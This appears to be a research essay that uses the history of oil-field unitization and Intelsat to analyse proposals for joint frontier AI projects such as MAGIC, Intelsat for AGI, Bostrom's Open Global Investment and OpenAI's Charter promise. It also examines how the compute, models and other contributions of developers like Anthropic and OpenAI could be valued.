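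The pattern extended beyond those seven fields. The *Oil and Gas Journal* ran feature articles on 21 Texas fields between 1950 and 1970, and at least 16 of them had more than one unit. Those fields may not be typical, because a trade magazine tends to write about large and troublesome ones. But partial units mattered, since the 15 largest alone produced 26 percent of the state's oil by 1971.

Companies in Oklahoma disagreed about as much, but they could form a unit without everyone's agreement. Since 1951, owners of 63 percent of the acreage have been able to ask the state to force the rest into a unit. In a random sample of 261 Oklahoma fields, Libecap and Wiggins found that 134, just over half, were unitized without unanimous approval. Support in those cases ranged from 67 to 99 percent. Texas required unanimity, so a single refusal there would have prevented a complete unit on any of the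 134. Some of the Oklahoma owners may have refused only because they had nothing to lose, since they knew the state would bring them in anyway.

One weakness of the files as evidence about motives is that they came from a large company, and large companies usually wanted units. The company's staff would naturally have thought that a small owner who asked for more was exaggerating, but he may have been right about his lease. This matters less for the theory, because if he was right and could not prove it, the talks still failed for the reason Wiggins and Libecap gave.

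Mohan and Goorha (2011) offer a different explanation in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*. They argue that unitization does not always make a field more valuable, because no unit contract can cover every contingency. A unit can have the opposite problem to a drilling race, the tragedy of the anticommons, where so many parties can block decisions that the resource is underused. If so, some of the companies that refused to join made a sound judgement about the unit.

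That is surely true of some fields, and it fits the quarrels at Prudhoe Bay. But it doesn't easily explain why companies signed readily in one setting and fought for years in another, when the contracts and physical benefits were much the same. The difference seems to have been how much the companies already knew.

### Before the drilling, or long after it

Before anyone has found oil, all the leases in a promising area look much alike. No company can tell whether a formula will favour it, so the negotiators can focus on the total gain and divide the unit by acreage. Once the first successful well comes in, some companies learn that their leases are more valuable than the rest, and they won't agree to a formula that ignores this.

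The American government has used this approach on federal land since 1930, when Congress changed the leasing law after a drilling race on the Kettleman Hills field in California cut into federal royalties. Companies on federal land usually form a unit within about six months of identifying a promising formation, and they split exploration costs by acreage. When the operator finds oil, the government marks out the proven land as a participating area, and only the leases inside it share the returns, again by acreage.

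Suppose A has 600 acres in the first participating area and B has 400, so they divide the output 60/40. If drilling then proves that 500 acres of C's land are productive too, the shares of A, B and C become 40, 27 and 33 percent. The owners only have to agree on where there is enough oil to be worth producing, and never have to estimate how much is under anyone's land. This method is rough, because a rich acre counts the same as a barely commercial one, but a company with a good lease at least doesn't have to share with the owners of dry ground.

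The federal system also lets a company back up its private opinion of its lease. If it thinks the operator is neglecting the lease, it can drill there at its own expense. If it finds recoverable oil, it can demand a place in the participating area, and the unit pays it back a multiple of its drilling costs. An owner who is bluffing would lose the money spent on the well, whereas in Texas and Oklahoma an owner could claim to have an excellent lease just by saying so at a meeting.

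Agreement becomes easier again late in a field's life. Years of production have shown how much each lease can yield, and with less oil left, companies gain less from a better share. Companies in Texas typically formed units only when the natural pressure had gone and they needed to inject water or gas. By then they had already drilled unnecessary wells and lost much of the pressure, so a unit could save less than it could have earlier.

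Libecap and Wiggins tested both halves of this argument with a regression on yearly figures for Wyoming, Oklahoma and Texas from 1948 to 1975. They measured depletion as the percentage of a state's known oil already produced. In Texas, each extra percentage point of depletion was associated with a 0.64-point increase in the share of output from complete units. The increase was 1.55 points in Oklahoma, presumably because 63 percent of the owners there could act without waiting for the rest. After allowing for depletion and field size, they estimated that in 1975 federal policy made Wyoming's share 59 points higher than Texas's, and Oklahoma's law made its share 14 points higher than Texas's.

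These estimates support the theory less firmly than their size suggests. Because the comparison covers only three states, the Wyoming figure includes the effect of anything else that set Wyoming apart. Federal leases were large, for example, so fewer companies had to agree. By contrast, about 85 leases on the Oklahoma City field in 1930 covered less than 50 acres each. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* similarly attributes part of the difference between Oklahoma and Texas to patterns of land ownership. Scholars have traditionally explained that difference by the political strength of large and small oil companies. Depletion also rises steadily with time, so its estimated effect may include that of anything else that made units more popular after the war.

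A comparison within the federal lands is more convincing. When companies there unitized, their leases lasted for the life of the unit and no longer counted towards a legal limit of 246,080 acres per company in each state. Companies on older federal fields, which had been drilled before anyone proposed a unit, could have had the same exemption from the acreage limit, yet their talks dragged on and often broke down. The exemption alone therefore probably doesn't explain why other companies on federal land signed early. Salt Creek, Wyoming's largest field, was an oil field from 1917 but had no unit until 1939. The files on such fields record the same disputes as those in Texas and Oklahoma.

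For companies to agree early, they must be ignorant of every advantage they might have, including those unrelated to geology. In East Texas, small owners knew that the quota rules favoured them before they knew anything about the rock. Libecap and Wiggins therefore doubted that early talks would go smoothly wherever the state had already given some companies an advantage over others.

Texas and Oklahoma allowed units only on land that companies had already developed, so companies could not form a unit before development, when agreement is easiest. Small producers had helped to write that rule. When Oklahoma first introduced compulsory units in 1945, they also won an exemption for older fields and a threshold of 85 percent, which the state later lowered. Opponents tried to repeal the law in 1947. By 1951, West Cement Medrano, one of the first compulsory units, was producing 70,000 barrels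 a day more than it would have without unitization, but higher output did little to satisfy owners who thought that the majority had taken part of their share.

### Redetermination

A third possibility is to sign early and correct the shares later. Libecap and Wiggins found no such corrections once a unit was running in the three states they studied. They attributed this to unit operation moving oil across the old lease lines, which destroys the evidence. After a few years, nobody can tell which lease a barrel came from, or which lease would have produced it if the companies had kept racing to pump.

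Companies in the North Sea got around this with contracts that usually base the shares on the amount of oil or gas in place before production. They agree in advance on the technical procedures for estimating that amount. New wells and seismic surveys can improve the estimate even after the oil has moved. The companies sign with provisional shares and recalculate them later, a process the industry calls redetermination.

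The contract specifies what triggers a redetermination, so an owner can't normally demand one whenever it thinks its share is too small. According to GEO ExPro, the trigger may be a major drilling programme, a new seismic survey, a set time after production begins, or the point at which the field has produced a certain fraction of its expected total output. A field may have several redeterminations, and Statfjord, a large field off Norway, had more than one.

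Each side prepares its own estimate, and if they can't agree, an outside expert decides under rules in the contract. Some contracts let the expert choose any figure, and others limit the choice to a range. Under the pendulum method, which an association of petroleum negotiators promotes, the expert makes an independent estimate and then must adopt whichever side's submission is closest to it.

Suppose A claims 60 percent of a field and B says A should have 48. The expert's estimate is 55. A's figure is 5 points away and B's is 7, so A gets 60. If A had claimed 65, it would have been 10 points away and received 48. Both sides therefore have a reason to be moderate, although the winner still gets more than the expert thinks it deserves. The method works best with two parties. With three, two allies could submit one bold figure and one cautious one, giving them two chances of coming closest.

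A new share usually applies to past costs as well as future ones. If the owners have spent $1 billion and A's share rises from 50 to 55 percent, A should have paid $550 million instead of $500 million, so it owes the others $50 million. It normally has to pay within a fixed period much shorter than the remaining life of the field, but it receives the extra oil gradually.

This led to a lawsuit over the Balmoral field in the British North Sea. The first redetermination increased one party's share, and that party went to court because it did not want the increase. Oil prices were low and the field had been expensive to develop, so the larger share would have cost the party more than it brought in. In the example above, A would be in the same position if it expected the remaining oil to earn the owners only $600 million. It would have to pay $50 million now for an extra 5 percent worth $30 million.

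In the Balmoral case, a company argued against its own lease, the reverse of what happened in Texas. This suggests that experts and better data can't remove the conflict by themselves. Each party still wants the answer that pays it most, and that answer can change with the oil price between the signing of the contract and the expert's report.

Redetermination is also expensive. A company may need a dedicated team for many months, sometimes years, to prepare its submission, and it has to pay for the expert and perhaps for lawyers. One percentage point of a large field can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so each side can justify the expense to its shareholders. But redetermination only moves money between the owners and doesn't produce more oil. It can also damage relations between companies that have to go on running the field together.

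For these reasons, some companies have accepted shares that they know may be wrong. In 1994, the owners of the Armada gas fields in the central North Sea agreed to one of the first contracts with fixed shares, although the project involved several fields and a complicated set of owners. On the Peik field, which straddles the border between Britain and Norway, the shares can change only if every party agrees. Other companies have swapped assets or bought each other out.

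In 2018 Mauritania and Senegal agreed to split the gas of the Greater Tortue/Ahmeyim field equally at first and to allow later redeterminations. The equal split was easy to accept because neither country had to treat it as final, but they may have to argue about the gas again when they know more about how much of it lies on each side of the border.

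## What joint frontier AI projects have been proposed?

People who propose joint AI projects usually keep some features of an oil unit and drop others.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international laboratory with the only legal right to develop advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", in which a group of democratic countries would own the project and hire private companies to build the systems. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in ordinary companies, without creating a new international body. Seven European countries have launched a joint laboratory, and OpenAI has promised to help a competitor under certain conditions.

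| Plan | Who joins | Development outside | Returns | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil unit | All or most leaseholders on a reservoir | None on the unit's land | Agreed participation shares | Usually one of the owners |
| MAGIC | States | Illegal above a compute limit | "Equitable" among member states | The consortium's own laboratory |
| European Future AI Lab | Seven countries and private partners | Continues | Non-profit | A new laboratory |
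| Intelsat for AGI | Founding states, then other countries and companies | Members ban frontier training | In proportion to investment | Companies under contract |
| Open Global Investment, one company | Shareholders worldwide | Governments may block or merge rivals | Profits for shareholders | The company |
| Open Global Investment, several companies | Shareholders worldwide | Companies keep competing | Profits for shareholders | Each company |
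| OpenAI's promise | OpenAI and one competitor | Continues elsewhere | Left to a later agreement | The competitor |

In an oil unit, the companies that were racing each other sign the contract. Under MAGIC or an Intelsat for AGI, states would sign the agreement, and AI companies would either give up their most advanced work or do it under contract. Only the one-company version of Bostrom's model and OpenAI's promise would combine the rival developers themselves.

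### A single legal developer

Hausenloy and colleagues want governments to control advanced AI before anyone trains it. They argue that a system might gain dangerous abilities during training, so an audit afterwards could come too late. Since AGI has no agreed definition, they would base the ban on how much compute a developer uses to train a model. A developer above a lower threshold would have to report to its government and accept audits. Training above a higher threshold would be illegal everywhere except at MAGIC. They suggested a limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations.

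Member states would make cloud-computing companies refuse any larger job. They would also keep a register of advanced chips and block chip exports to countries that stayed outside the treaty or broke it. This looked manageable in 2023 because one researcher estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model.

A compute limit works only as long as compute is a good guide to a model's capability. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given model every year, a model that once took 10^24 operations would take about 3 × 10^22 after five years. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the limit would have to fall over time and might eventually become unworkable. Each cut would bring more organisations under the ban, making it harder to enforce while dangerous models needed less compute to build.

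MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and would build stronger models only after proving the earlier ones safe. Its scientists would work in closed groups, could be imprisoned for leaks, and could not do similar work after they left. A single secretive laboratory might well slow safety research, so the proposal also allows for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, though this would be less secure.

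The member states would share the benefits "equitably", but the proposal has no formula for this. That might not matter at first, because MAGIC would start with narrow scientific systems. The recipe for a new medicine, for example, costs almost nothing to copy, and one country's use of it leaves no less for the others. Hausenloy and colleagues expect later profits from automating a large part of the world's work, and these would have to be divided, like barrels of oil. By then the members would have given up their own projects and would be arguing over shares with few alternatives.

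Under MAGIC, AI companies would get no share. Their investors would lose the right to build the companies' most valuable product, and the proposal includes no compensation. MAGIC looks more like a law that closes everyone's wells and opens a public one than like a unitized oil field.

Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to their proposal. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first ban large training runs at home and then turn the bans into a treaty. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, pairs it with a global cap on compute so that the laboratory would not have to race anyone. If the cap held, it would end the race even without a joint laboratory. The laboratory's purpose would be to let research continue.

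### Laboratories on the model of CERN

CERN lets its member countries share a particle collider that few of them could afford alone. A country gives up little by joining, since it has no collider of its own to close. Countries and companies with AI data centres would give up much more by joining a similar AI project. Bostrom points out that a "CERN for AGI" would not by itself remove competing companies or stop powerful countries from setting up national projects. It would become a monopoly only if every capable country also agreed to ban frontier development outside the project. He doubts that it could keep secrets with staff from all over the world, or work as fast as a company, though he thinks the great powers might accept it more readily than an American project.

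The latest laboratory of this kind is the European Future AI Lab. Seven countries launched it in Paris as a non-profit, with public computing time and €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts its initial funding at more than €1 billion, which presumably includes public money. The lab should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

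Private commitments to the laboratory come to €160 million a year. Bostrom wrote in 2025 that frontier companies' capital needs were heading for hundreds of billions of dollars, so the laboratory has little hope of matching them on compute. Its founders want to rely less on American and Chinese providers, not to end the race, which makes them similar to a few small leaseholders on an oil field pooling their money to drill one more well.

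Even so, the laboratory might give European governments something to bargain with later. MacAskill lists a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI", among the threats allies could use to get the United States into a joint project.

### Shares instead of a treaty

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model builds on the current ownership of AI companies. By mid-2025 anyone with access to a stock market could buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, and big investors from friendly countries could probably negotiate stakes in private developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Bostrom proposes spreading this ownership more widely, strengthening the companies' governance, and having governments promise not to seize them. The model is for AGI powerful enough to transform the economy and national security. He intends it for the period before full superintelligence, after which people may need quite different institutions.

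Bostrom describes two versions of his proposal and does not choose between them. In one, a single American company called AGI Corp takes the lead. Foreign governments may buy its shares, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent per country. Friendly governments could subsidise it, restrict its competitors' access to chips and waive antitrust law so that it can buy those competitors. In the other, several companies keep competing.

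He prefers company law, which courts and investors already understand, to a new treaty body. Rich and powerful shareholders in many countries would also have a reason to oppose the company's nationalisation. A rival state that owns shares may feel slightly less need to race, although he expects some states to run their own projects anyway.

In Bostrom's model, shareholders' votes need not be proportional to their profits. In his illustration, all shares earn the same profit, but one class carries 1 vote per share, another 10 and a third 1,000. A founder who owned 1 percent of the company in top-class shares, while everyone else held bottom-class shares, would have 1,000 votes for every 99 held by the others, or 91 percent of the total. Bostrom would like both votes and profits to be widely spread, but his model does not guarantee it.

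In the one-company version, AGI Corp would buy out its competitors, which oil companies seldom managed to do. It would have to agree on a price with each competitor, whose managers know more about their own unreleased models than any buyer does. If AGI Corp paid in its own shares, the price would in effect be a participation share, and the two sides would argue about the same thing as the owners of a Texas oil field. Governments could push a reluctant competitor to sell, but its investors might fairly call that confiscation, which Bostrom wants governments to rule out.

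If several companies remain, investors can protect themselves by buying shares in all of them, as he suggests. An investor with 5 percent of every company has much the same interest as an oil company with 5 percent of a unit, because the investor gains nothing when one company profits at another's expense. Such investors might prefer a slower race. But the managers who set the pace usually have their money and reputation in one company, so the investors would have to restrain them.

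Bostrom also defends the model as fairer than an American government project, which would leave out 95.8 percent of the world's people. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. If all Americans owned a project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. This is a small improvement, and he accepts that a United Nations project could include more people, but he thinks today's powers would be unlikely to fund one.

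### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI's Charter, which the programmer Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

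OpenAI would judge for itself whether the other project was close enough to AGI and safety-conscious enough, and two developers with similar models could each believe they were ahead. The Charter also gives OpenAI no share of what the other project earns. An oil company making the same promise would be offering to close its wells and lend its crews to a neighbour before agreeing on its share of the production.

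The promise was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. OpenAI had cited it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) to publish the Charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. This duty to publish the promise is weaker than a duty to assist anyone. Under the same agreement, OpenAI's non-profit parent must give the state 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

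Altman (2026) left the promise out of *Our principles*, a new list from April 2026. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise, but its chief executive no longer seems to give it much prominence.

In October 2026, Sam Altman discussed with OpenAI staff a full merger of the main AI laboratories, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a report in The Information. Under this "Demis plan", presumably named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the merged laboratories would put their best models under an international organisation. The two alternatives he described were a company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else and an inspectorate like the International Atomic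 Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. Altman preferred the inspectorate and opposed control by one company, but he said that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for others to agree.

This is a second-hand account of an internal meeting, not a company plan, and it includes no merger terms. It suggests that laboratory leaders had started to take the idea seriously, and that the Charter's promise would have little effect while several developers were at similar stages of progress.

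### Rules for separate developers

Most proposals from companies and governments in the second half of 2026 would leave the developers separate. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a common standards body, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A month later, 虎嗅网 reported that they could not agree on whether the body should test models itself or leave that to others. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body.

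Altman and Greg Brockman went further on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want the laboratories to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. But they also wrote that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, which is an argument against merging the laboratories.

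Such limits resemble prorationing quotas, which were easier to agree on than unitization but left oil companies plenty of room to compete.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a more drastic slowdown that also stops short of a merger. Humanity would delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Publication would remove much of the kind of private information that made it so hard for oil companies to agree to unitize. It would also take away the leaders' main advantage, and unlike the members of a unit, they would receive no share of the whole in return.

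### The history of Intelsat

The closest working precedent for a joint AI project is the satellite consortium Intelsat, which countries set up in 1964 and privatised in 2001. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), but they also recommend it as a model, so their favourable judgements warrant some caution.

In the summer of 1960, the telephone company AT&T told American regulators that it wanted to build a global satellite system. AT&T handled almost all international calls from the United States and had done some of the most important satellite research. But its satellites would have moved across the sky in medium orbits, so it would have needed many of them, as well as expensive ground stations. Most calls were between the United States and Europe, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries.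 The US government wanted to reach those countries before the Soviet Union did, and it did not want AT&T to have a monopoly.

President Kennedy committed the United States to a global communications satellite system in May 1961. Officials then argued about who should own it. The Defense Department favoured a private owner because it thought legislation would take too long, while the State Department wanted a public one that could negotiate with other governments. In 1962 Congress settled on a private company under some government influence, the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT. Telephone companies and other carriers got half of its shares, and the public got the rest. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. COMSAT raised $200 million, about $2 billion in today's money, and investors would have bought more.

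The US government had promised an international system without consulting any other country or working out how it would run. European countries considered threatening to build a rival but lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc, and the United States brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The United States also kept the talks away from the United Nations, where most countries would have wanted one vote each. The parties signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress created COMSAT.

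Members contributed capital and paid for the service they used. In exchange, they received a return on their investment and free access to the system's inventions and technical data. They could also expect manufacturing contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their companies were competitive on price and quality. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

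Votes depended on how much each member used the system, which was at first estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which helped the United States because of its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes. The founders' shares would shrink as other countries joined, but newcomers could never hold more than 17 percent in total, so the American share could not fall below 50.5 percent. These figures, from Forethought, are not quite consistent, because reducing 60.1 percent by 17 percent gives 49.9 percent. An opening share of about 61 percent would fit better.

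The United States could block any decision, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed the support of other members with 12.5 percent of the votes. If it wanted to approve a launch contract and all the European members objected, the contract would fail at first, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them. After 60 days without agreement, the requirement for budgets, contracts, launches and satellites fell to 8.5 percent, so the support of those three countries would be enough. If the Europeans voted together, they could therefore only delay these decisions, but they could permanently block the United States on other important matters. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

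COMSAT launched the system's first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. By 1969 the system reached every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It used geostationary satellites, as the American government had wanted. These stay above one point on the Earth, so they need simpler ground stations.

Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink. The Europeans had accepted American control in 1964 partly because the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later, when Europe would be in a stronger position. The United States cared most about the early decisions, especially which type of satellite to use, and was willing to give up some influence afterwards.

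The second negotiation took longer, starting in February 1969 and ending in May 1971, when delegates agreed on a text after Japan and Australia had proposed a compromise. The new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the country used the system, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat over a transition that ended in 1979. Each country got one vote in a new assembly, although votes in another body still depended on use. Members also got a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the interim agreements had forbidden.

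The Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. Intelsat had to compete with domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. This competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules forbade it to charge poor countries more, so it had to cut prices there too. Rich members lost interest in supporting it. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to use satellites to win friends, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

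Forethought counts Intelsat's early years as a success, and on speed and coverage they clearly were. They are weaker evidence that a treaty can preserve a monopoly. Intelsat dominated while few others could build a satellite network, and many of its members built their own once they were able to.

### An Intelsat for AGI

A plan MacAskill wrote for Forethought would start a joint project with nine founding countries. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of chips. Other countries and companies could buy in later. The United States would hold a narrow majority of the votes. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work.

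The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill admits that this would bring AGI sooner, but he would accept that in exchange for a lead big enough to let the project stop for months at a time without a competitor catching up. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of skill. As with Intelsat, the first treaty would be temporary. Its members would replace it within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner.

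He only tentatively supports all this. He worries that an international project would be slow and bureaucratic and would concentrate power, and he is not confident that it would be better than well-regulated private development.

In Forethought's study of Intelsat, MacAskill and Hadshar also acknowledge four differences between satellites and AGI. The first is the amount of money involved. They put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at more than $600 billion, and AGI could be worth far more. They think this makes agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth a lot. The oil evidence suggests the opposite, because each percentage point of a larger field was also more worth fighting over.

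AGI would also matter more to armed forces than satellites did. Even with satellites, the military kept separate systems, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting full access to a few close allies, which would make a joint project more practical but leave out most of the world.

The other two differences concern who holds the technology. The American government paid for much of the early satellite research and owned every launcher, whereas private companies lead in AI and own nearly all the chips. The United States also depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites, above all on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands for making chips. This gives the allies more bargaining power, but also a reason to hold out for better terms.

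Private AI companies are probably the biggest obstacle to copying Intelsat. In 1964 Intelsat's members were mostly future customers, and Congress had acted before AT&T could build its satellite network. This made Intelsat more like an oil-field unit on federal land, where companies signed before they drilled, than like one in Texas. AI companies have already spent heavily and built models they would have to hand over or stop improving. Intelsat's founders could also base votes on telephone traffic, which was easy to estimate, although the United States still got its long-distance domestic calls included. It is much less obvious what AI developers could base votes on.

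## How could each party's contribution to an AI project be valued?

The members of a joint AI project would have to compare about ten contributions that have no common unit, such as chips, trained models, power stations and the right to sell in a large market. The owners at Prudhoe Bay had just two products to compare, oil and gas, and took until 2000 to agree on one set of shares covering both.

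### What the parties would bring

| Contribution | What outsiders can measure | What stays secret or in dispute | How it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Power supply, spending | Exact chips, contract terms | Newer chips do more for the same money |
| Trained models | Test results and prices, after release | Unreleased models | Someone releases a better or cheaper one |
| Unpublished methods | Almost nothing | Nearly everything | Rivals find them, or staff take them along |
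| Staff | Headcount, some pay | Whose work matters most | People leave |
| Data | Volume, licences | Quality, overlap with other members' data | Some goes out of date |
| Customers | Revenue, number of accounts | Whether they would stay | They change supplier |
| Money | The full amount | Nothing | Slowly, through inflation |
| Chip supply (states) | Output of factories and machines | Whether the state would really cut it off | Other countries build factories |
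| Energy (states) | Power stations, grid capacity | How fast the state would grant permits | Slowly |
| Market access (states) | Size of the economy | Whether the state would really close it | Slowly |

A member's compute is hard to count because AI developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have. The research organisation Epoch AI explains in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that it often has to estimate compute from power capacity and spending. It expresses each fleet as the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would have the same peak speed. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Peak speed doesn't measure how much useful work a developer gets from its chips, so two members with the same H100 count could still disagree about whose compute is worth more.

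The price of compute is also unstable. AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, a developer could match a $100 million fleet for about $77 million a year later and $46 million after three years. But in the first months of 2026, a shortage pushed the hourly price of AI chips up by about 30 percent, so old chips became more valuable for a while.

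OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so they would contribute contracts rather than chips. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had signed commitments of about $895.4 billion by November 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A joint project that took over these contracts would also take over the payments, so a contract to pay $100 for compute that would now cost $130 would be worth only $30. If the market price fell to $80, the contract would be a liability of $20. Anthropic told investors that the $5 billion of compute it rented at short notice in the third quarter cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, so those contracts had some value, at least at that quarter's prices.

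Outsiders can test a model after its release, but the model may not stay valuable for long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 4, 2026. On September 30 it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched Astra on a test of complex software tasks at about a fifth of the cost, according to a Chinese report that draws partly on The Information (孙, 2026, *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*). If a joint project had given OpenAI shares in exchange for Astra in early September, the release of Sol could have made that contribution less valuable within four weeks.

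Unpublished methods are the hardest contributions to value. A buyer can't judge a method without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay for it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. An oil company that shows its neighbours its drilling records still has the oil under its lease, but an AI developer that explains a training method can't take the explanation back if the talks fail. An outside expert could train two small models, one with the method and one without, and report only the difference in performance, though a method that helps a small model may do little for a large one.

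Staff have a market price because companies bid for them. In late 2025, for example, Meta offered top researchers very large pay packages. But these prices depend on competition that a joint project would end. If three companies competing for a researcher merged, she would earn less, and she might then go elsewhere or start her own company. No member can promise that its staff will stay, and those who leave will still know the methods.

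Anthropic's typical customer spent about nine times as much as it had the year before, but Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic would still have to pay its compute bills.

A state would mostly contribute permission, or a promise not to obstruct. In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that governments could order chips years ahead, commission power stations and waive environmental rules. He also lists threats that American allies could make, such as withholding chipmaking machines or closing their markets to American AI. A waiver might cost a government almost nothing and save the project a year. Its fair price could lie anywhere between the government's cost and the value of that year to the project, and no market exists to narrow the range.

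### What the leading developers have

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also gives third-quarter revenue for both companies. The best public estimates of compute are in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), though these are for December 2025.

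| Developer | Company value, late 2026 | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Compute used (million H100 equivalents) | Compute owned (million H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $10 billion | 1.74 | Very little |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google | Part of Google | 1.58 | About 5 (all of Google) |
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | $17 billion | 1.19 | Very little |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Part of Meta | Part of Meta | 1.00 | About 2.3 (all of Meta) |
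| SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX | Part of SpaceX | 0.62 | About 0.55 (two main sites) |

Three of the five developers belong to larger companies, so they have no separate market value. An appraiser would have to value Google DeepMind separately from Google's search engine and cloud business, and from the chips that all three share. This is partly why estimates of its compute are so uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent range is about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, so Google DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI or much less.

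If the five developers divided shares in a project by the compute they use, OpenAI would get 28 percent, Google DeepMind 26, Anthropic 19, Meta 16 and SpaceXAI 10. If they divided them by the compute their parent companies own, Google would get about 64 percent, Meta 29 and SpaceX 7. OpenAI and Anthropic would get almost nothing, although they have the two largest AI businesses with their own published valuations.

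A single rental contract can also change the parties' shares under a formula based on use. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic. On the December figures, that would raise Anthropic's share from 19 to 24 percent and cut SpaceXAI's from 10 to 5 percent. Neither share would change under a formula based on ownership.

Google's position would be especially awkward because it would contribute Google DeepMind, rent chips to Anthropic under commitments of about $121 billion, and own some of Anthropic's shares. It might care less than the others about which party got credit for a particular chip, as long as it had a stake in that party.

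### Six ways to divide two companies

Suppose that only Anthropic and OpenAI formed a joint project and that they used a single measure to set their shares.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Business spending on access to models | about 66% | about 34% |
| Third-quarter revenue | 63% | 37% |
| Company value | 55% | 45% |
| Money from one large fundraising each in 2026 | 49% | 51% |
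| Compute used, December 2025 | 41% | 59% |
| Spending on rented compute, 2025 | about 29% | about 71% |

The two companies' combined valuation is $2.75 trillion, so the gap of 37 percentage points between the highest and lowest figures for Anthropic is worth about $1 trillion. Even the two measures of compute differ by 12 points. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen sharply towards the end of 2025. If so, the year's total would understate the compute it had in December.

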